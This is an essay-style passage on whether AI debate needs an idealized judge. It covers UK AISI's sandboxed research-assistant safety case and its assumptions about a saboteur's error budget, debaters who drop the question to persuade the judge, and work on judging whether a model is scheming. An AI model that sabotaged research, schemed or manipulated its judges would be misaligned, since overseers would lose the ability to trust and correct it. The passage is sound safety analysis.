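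The test relies on a moral belief, but most people share it. Researchers could also test for other factors that nearly everyone considers irrelevant, such as which résumé the judge reads first, and reject judges whose verdicts depend on them. They might also train judges to decline questions they can't judge well. Researchers could do all of this without defining the ideal employer.

In the kidney case, researchers could swap the two patients' names or change their hair colour and check that the verdict stays the same. The judge who cares most about years of life would pass, and so would the one who cares most about keeping faith with people who have waited. A stricter test could require the judge to reach the same verdict after reading the letters as after reading the charts, but the researchers would first have to decide whether the letters distract the judge or inform them.

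## Can debate leave value questions out?

The third reply to the charge is that debate doesn't need to handle value questions yet. A developer could give debaters only questions on which the judge's values hardly matter, such as whether a program runs faster after a change, and leave decisions about allocating kidneys to hospitals. If debate can make AI systems honest about factual questions, people can use those systems for safety research and settle questions about values later.

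Someone who gives this reply can admit that they don't know who the idealized judge is on moral questions. But the reply works only if developers can keep those questions out of debates and the questions can wait.

### Research in a sealed data centre

UK AISI's 2025 safety case includes a restriction of this kind. It covers a hypothetical system that helps an AI company with its own research. Developers may ask the system conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, but not questions that involve "(some notion of) value judgements". One sample question is how a program that operates a computer should store earlier context for reuse (caching). Another is how to make each specialized part of a neural network handle one identifiable thing, so that switching the part off makes the network forget that thing and little else. Each task would take a person 5 to 15 days.

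The company would run two copies. One talks to developers and can't run any code. The other works in a data centre with no outside connection, where it can use the computers without restriction for perhaps twelve hours. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

UK AISI expects people to judge such questions with less systematic error because moral and emotional biases probably matter less in AI research, though people will still make ordinary reasoning mistakes. The setting is also meant to be low-stakes, Christiano's term for situations where a few decisions can do only a little damage. Debate training would never remove every error, so the developer has to show that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

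Suppose the system takes 10,000 actions before each reset, and one in 2,000 is bad, for an average of five bad actions. If sabotaging a paper without being caught would take at least fifty, the margin is wide. UK AISI makes the calculation stricter by assuming that every error is as harmful as possible, as if a skilled saboteur had chosen it. Developers would also keep training the system while it worked, so that its error rate didn't rise.

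This reasoning works for mistakes that somebody can eventually recognize. If the system is wrong about which program is faster, a later measurement will reveal it. But if the judges care more about speed than about users' privacy, the system may favour speed in every design it proposes, which could be far more than five times in 10,000. Further training with the same judges will keep it that way. Nobody could identify those choices as errors without a different standard to compare them with.

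UK AISI doesn't expect the most dangerous systems to be low-stakes. It hopes that earlier systems, under careful conditions, could do the research that makes later ones safe. One commenter on the safety case doubted that there would be much time between AI competent enough to help and radically superhuman AI. One of the researchers replied that they were more optimistic.

### Trying to help without knowing what is good

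Christiano has long separated the goal of building an AI system that tries to do what its operator wants from the goal of building one that knows the operator's ideal values, meaning those the operator would hold after long reflection. He uses "alignment" for the first goal, which people now often call intent alignment.

An AI assistant trying to help a transplant surgeon doesn't need a theory of fair organ allocation. It can look up survival figures, ask how the hospital weighs waiting time, and stop when the surgeon tells it to. If debate only has to produce assistants like this, nobody has to define a judge who knows which patient deserves a kidney.

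Another commenter on the safety case made a similar distinction between questions whose true answer takes a lot of computation to find and questions, including ethical ones, that have no answer beyond what people decide after weighing their intuitions against each other. The commenter accepted that people could achieve intent alignment and then lose most of the future's value by deliberating badly, but considered this a separate problem from getting debate to work.

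Intent alignment still takes a little idealization. Suppose the surgeon asks for "the best match" at the end of a long shift, and the assistant finds a patient who matches perfectly but is too ill for surgery. To decide whether the assistant did what the surgeon wanted, a judge will consider what the surgeon would have said if they had known about the illness. This is what Yudkowsky called a short-distance wish, because the surgeon would agree that the patient was unsuitable as soon as somebody explained the illness. The judge can also check by asking the surgeon, which nobody can do with a person who has thought for a thousand years. So I think Christiano's distinction makes the problem smaller on questions like this.

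### Handing the question back

When an assistant doesn't know what its operator values, Irving and Askell would have it hand disputed questions back to people, who can delay a potentially catastrophic decision and gather more data. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, they admit that inaction may not be the best choice, but call it "hopefully safe" because it leaves people roughly where they would be without powerful AI.

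This can work for the kidney even though the hospital can't wait. The AI system can decline to recommend a patient, and the hospital's doctors will then decide as they would have without the system. Their decision may be bad, but the system won't have made it worse.

The fallback is weaker when the decision is about AI itself. In 2019, Irving and Askell compared inaction with a world without powerful AI. By 2026, Irving expected superintelligence within perhaps two or three years. Asked by 80,000 Hours when developers should slow down, he said "now", and that a careful analysis would probably put the right time in the past. He didn't think anyone could stop progress altogether, but he guessed that agreement among fewer than ten people could slow it.

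Suppose a company asks its AI system whether to train a more powerful model, and the system replies that people need more time to deliberate. The company may have only a week before a competitor goes ahead. The system's inaction doesn't make anyone else wait, so what happens next depends on whoever is in the biggest hurry.

### Which questions are free of values?

The system also has to recognize which questions to hand back. Irving and Askell doubted that researchers could cleanly separate facts from values when training a model. They wrote that if people rate statements as better or worse, the better ones might include "rain falls from clouds", "rain is good for plants" and "many people dislike rain". A botanist can test the second statement even though it contains the word "good", and a survey can settle the third even though it concerns values. A filter that looked for evaluative words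 would therefore make many mistakes.

Asking what would settle a question is more reliable. The table lists what would settle some questions that might come up in AI research.

| Question | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new caching method use less memory on this test? | Factual | Running the test |
| Would it save memory for most users? | Factual | Evidence about what users do |
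| Which caching method is appropriate for this program? | Mixed | Tests, and a decision about how much a saving is worth |
| Is this paper useful? | Mixed | What the paper establishes, and what its readers need |
| Which research project is most important? | Largely evaluative | Forecasts, and a view about which harms are worst |
| Is the next model safe enough to release? | Largely evaluative | The chance of harm, and a decision about how much risk to accept |

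The question about an appropriate caching method resembles one of UK AISI's examples. A program that stores less context is cheaper to run, but it may lose a user's instruction not to delete a folder. Somebody has to decide how many lost instructions the saving is worth, and developers can do this before the debate by asking for the cheapest method that loses fewer than one instruction in a thousand. Alice and Bob then debate a purely factual question, because a person has already made the value judgement by choosing the number.

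Developers could treat "useful" in the same way. UK AISI would check a finished paper through debates on questions such as whether it is informative relative to the original question. Developers could instead ask whether the paper reports the size of an effect in each of five models. But they can't write a target like this for every choice a system makes in twelve hours of research. The safety case also calls for debates on whether something is "the right next action" for answering the research question, and a judge can't decide that without some idea of what makes research worth doing. UK AISI acknowledges that checks on the finished paper might miss true but subtly misleading statements, or poor framing.

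The copy that talks to developers has to judge what is "important" because one of its jobs is to help them prioritize research. Suppose Alice recommends studying whether models manipulate lonely people, and Bob recommends studying whether they help criminals break into banks. Alice and Bob may agree about how many people each problem would affect and how likely each project is to succeed. The judge still has to compare harm to people's relationships with harm to their savings, which is no more factual than comparing years of life with years of waiting.

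"Safe enough" is harder still. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that a new model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a good chance of speeding up the search for a cancer treatment. The judge can't determine by experiment whether 1% is low enough. Someone with advanced cancer may reasonably accept a risk that a healthy person with young children would refuse, and both would bear it.

In this case, debate could establish the 1% and leave the decision to people. Most questions that matter to a developer are partly factual and partly evaluative, so keeping values out would mean dividing the work on each question between debate and people. This is a sensible way to use debate, but someone must notice each value judgement and remove it from the question before the judge makes it.

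### The answer nobody asked for

Even if developers manage to ask only factual questions, the judge's values could still decide the debate, according to the essay *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*. In its main example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers "4". Bob ignores the question, describes a practical way to make human extinction less likely, and argues convincingly that the world will be better off if he wins.

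The argument that Bob will win has four steps:

1. A judge who cares about consequences will choose the verdict that does the most good, at least when a lot is at stake.
2. A very capable debater nearly always knows something more valuable than the answer to the question.
3. The judge can use Bob's plan whoever wins, but the verdict also trains the debaters. Rewarding Bob teaches them to volunteer valuable information in future.
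4. The judge therefore rewards Bob, and the debaters learn to ignore questions.

The essay compares this to people in a burning building who ask two advisers when to have lunch. One tells them about the fire, and the other recommends one o'clock. Nearly everybody would want to encourage the first adviser.

The author acknowledges that ignoring the question does no harm in itself if Bob's information really is valuable. But developers lose control of the training. Even if they restrict the questions to caching, the debaters can talk about whatever would most improve the world, and the judge then has to decide a question that is almost entirely about values. A dishonest debater also has more room to mislead, because a plan to save the world appeals to a judge's hopes more than the answer "4" does. Irving and colleagues' sample instruction to reward "the most useful true thing" could make this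 worse, since a judge might reasonably think Bob's plan is more useful than the answer to a sum.

The author is more than 99% confident that the problem exists for perfect play before human judges of this kind, and about 70% confident that it matters in practice and that they haven't missed an easy solution.

The simplest solution is to fix the set of answers in advance. If the debaters can only say yes or no, Bob can put his plan only in his arguments. The judge could still choose the wrong answer because of its consequences, but the author thinks that fixed answers seem to remove the problem in practice. UK AISI's check on whether a paper contains untrue claims has this form, but many tasks people want AI to do, including writing the paper, do not. A fixed list of answers can even be unsafe if the only good answer is that the question rests on a misunderstanding.

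Another solution is to find a judge who always follows the rules, whom the author calls "Kant 2.0". The author doubts that such a person would hold out against very persuasive debaters, and wouldn't want an AI system to learn its values from someone who would keep discussing lunch in a burning building. So developers who try to keep the judge's values out of debate can end up choosing a judge for having unusual values.

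A commenter on the essay replied more directly that they would mark "4" as correct and still be very interested in Bob's plan. If rewarding Bob would spoil the training, a sensible judge would know this and wouldn't do it. A judge who rewarded Bob anyway must have been irrational or manipulated, and the essay would then be describing a more familiar problem. The author answered that a judge might agree with the rule in general but become convinced that this case was an exception. Sometimes the judge would be right, which would make it harder for others to tell a justified exception from a successful manipulation.

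I find the commenter's reply convincing for most debates. An examiner who finds a promising cancer treatment in the margin of a math exam can grade the math as usual and then call a hospital. The reply is weaker if debaters become so persuasive that they can talk almost anyone out of a rule. The essay doesn't include an experiment on how persuasive they would have to be, and its author asks readers to suggest one. Even the commenter's judge has to care about keeping to the question, but nearly everybody could agree on that value, and developers could write it down in a sentence.

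### Factual questions that people judge badly

A question can be entirely factual and still need a better judge than any real person. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) divides research tasks into crisp ones, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy ones, which don't. Proving a theorem is crisp, whereas deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy, and experts may reasonably disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, are easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, worry about those on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

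Their main example is deciding whether a new AI system is scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. This is a question of fact, but nobody can safely answer it by putting the system in a position to do serious harm and watching. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or smaller models deliberately trained to misbehave, and then judge how much the results reveal about the new system.

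People have often made such judgements badly. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Later experiments corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues fear that an overconfident verdict about a dangerous AI system could lead to catastrophe before anyone could correct it.

Combining evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten papers each describe a test that a scheming system would have a 10% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But suppose all ten tests rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and a scheming system would pass every one. The chance of missing it is then about one in ten. A reader who overlooked the shared theory would underestimate that chance by a factor of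 about a billion, even if every paper reported its own result correctly.

Automation could make these errors harder to find. Training a system for human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research system that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

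Debate might help by breaking a fuzzy question into smaller ones. But some of the smaller questions will be fuzzy too, such as how relevant one experiment is to whether the next system is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate has no good way to recombine answers that are only probable and depend on one another. They think breaking up a question is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often this is true in alignment research.

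Leaving out value questions doesn't remove the need for an idealized judge. Researchers who say that a real judge gave an experiment too much weight must have some idea of how much weight a better judge would have given it. This idealization is easier than the one needed in the kidney case, because there is a fact for the better judge to get right. Researchers can test a method on finished projects whose results an AI system hasn't seen, or on questions that experts can judge and other people can't, and adjust it until it gives the known answers.

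Values can affect even these factual judgements, because people want some answers to be true. In an online comment about systematic bias in debate, Irving noted that many organizations plan to automate safety research this way, and that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". A judge who has spent three years on a scheme may find the experiments that support it especially relevant. If Alice argues that the scheme works and Bob argues that it doesn't, Alice will learn to dwell on those experiments.

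Resolution, which Irving co-founded, cites Bowkis and colleagues in its launch statement. It expects some mistakes to be very hard to catch in any work that relies on research taste, meaning judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. It plans to check theory against experiment, so that each can screen out errors the other misses, but it isn't confident that automated research will succeed in time. Research taste is partly skill at predicting what will work, but it also includes a view of what is worth finding out, so the question of which research is important arises here too.

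### Can philosophy wait?

The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued for years that people can't safely put such questions off. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he writes that a good long-term future seems to depend on answering many philosophical questions that people find very hard. He lists five ways this might go well:

- People solve the important problems first and program in the answers.
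- People come to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to program that instead.
- AI systems learn to do philosophy from people, or from simulations of them.
- Everyone agrees to halt technological progress and reflect, perhaps for thousands or millions of years.
- AI systems stay under their users' control and keep them safe until enough users have worked out the answers.

The last of these five is closest to using debate now and settling values later. Dai thinks something would probably go wrong with any of them.

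One of his worries about waiting is that people's values could get worse in the meantime. An AI system that keeps asking its user about unfamiliar choices might unintentionally change what the user cares about, and other people's systems might do so deliberately. He also expects AI to speed up technology more than philosophy, partly because companies will pay more for technology. People would then face harder moral choices sooner, with less time to think about each.

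The AI researcher Rohin Shah was more hopeful in an exchange below the post. He thought that careful overseers could warn an AI system about this danger, and that the system could hold back risky questions until people understood them better. He also thought people could work on philosophy with the system's help, which should be easier than doing so alone today. He suspected that AI might narrow the gap between technology and philosophy, because humans are only just capable of philosophy, leaving much room for improvement. But he called his intuitions about this fragile and probably wrong. Dai replied that AI might not help much if nobody had made progress on understanding philosophical reasoning by then, and that people might never undo a change for the worse in their values.

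Dai raised the problem again in 2025, in a discussion with Irving below UK AISI's safety case. Debaters might ask a judge a question unlike any the judge had considered, and the judge might then answer in confusion or need a great deal of time for philosophical thought. Dai added that philosophers easily accept mistaken ideas and are hard to talk out of them. His example was the split between analytic and continental philosophy, two traditions that have developed separately.

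Irving broadly shared the concern but was more optimistic, and compared philosophy with physics. Newton's theory is wrong, but physicists knew the speeds and sizes at which they had tested it, and they noticed its limits long before they had a replacement. Similarly, debaters might be unable to teach people a better moral theory but still be able to show that a question lies outside the range where the present one is reliable. The system could then decline to answer. Irving acknowledged that this would limit what people could do with AI, and that it would fail if accepting the limit put people at a competitive disadvantage. Dai doubted the comparison, because people can see that their philosophical theories fail on some questions but can't say exactly where they hold.

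Irving's approach could work in the kidney case. A rule that gives the kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life seems fine when all the patients have waited equally long. If one patient has waited five years longer than the others, Bob can point out that the rule ignores this, even if he doesn't know what the right rule is. The system can then leave that case to the hospital.

Some people hope that rough answers about values will be good enough. When 80,000 Hours asked Irving whether successful alignment research would let people specify a superintelligent system's goals exactly, he said they wouldn't manage it until it was too late, and that the only hope is that the target doesn't have to be so precise. Resolution nevertheless includes philosophy among its first research areas.

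Postponing a question about values can also settle it by accident. Suppose a company leaves moral questions for later and asks its AI system a technical question about how to train the next model that predicts judges' verdicts. The system recommends training it on transplant surgeons' verdicts because they are the most consistent, and the debate about this recommendation is entirely factual. When the company returns years later to the question of who should get a kidney, its judge model has already learned from the surgeons to give the most weight to how long the kidney will last.
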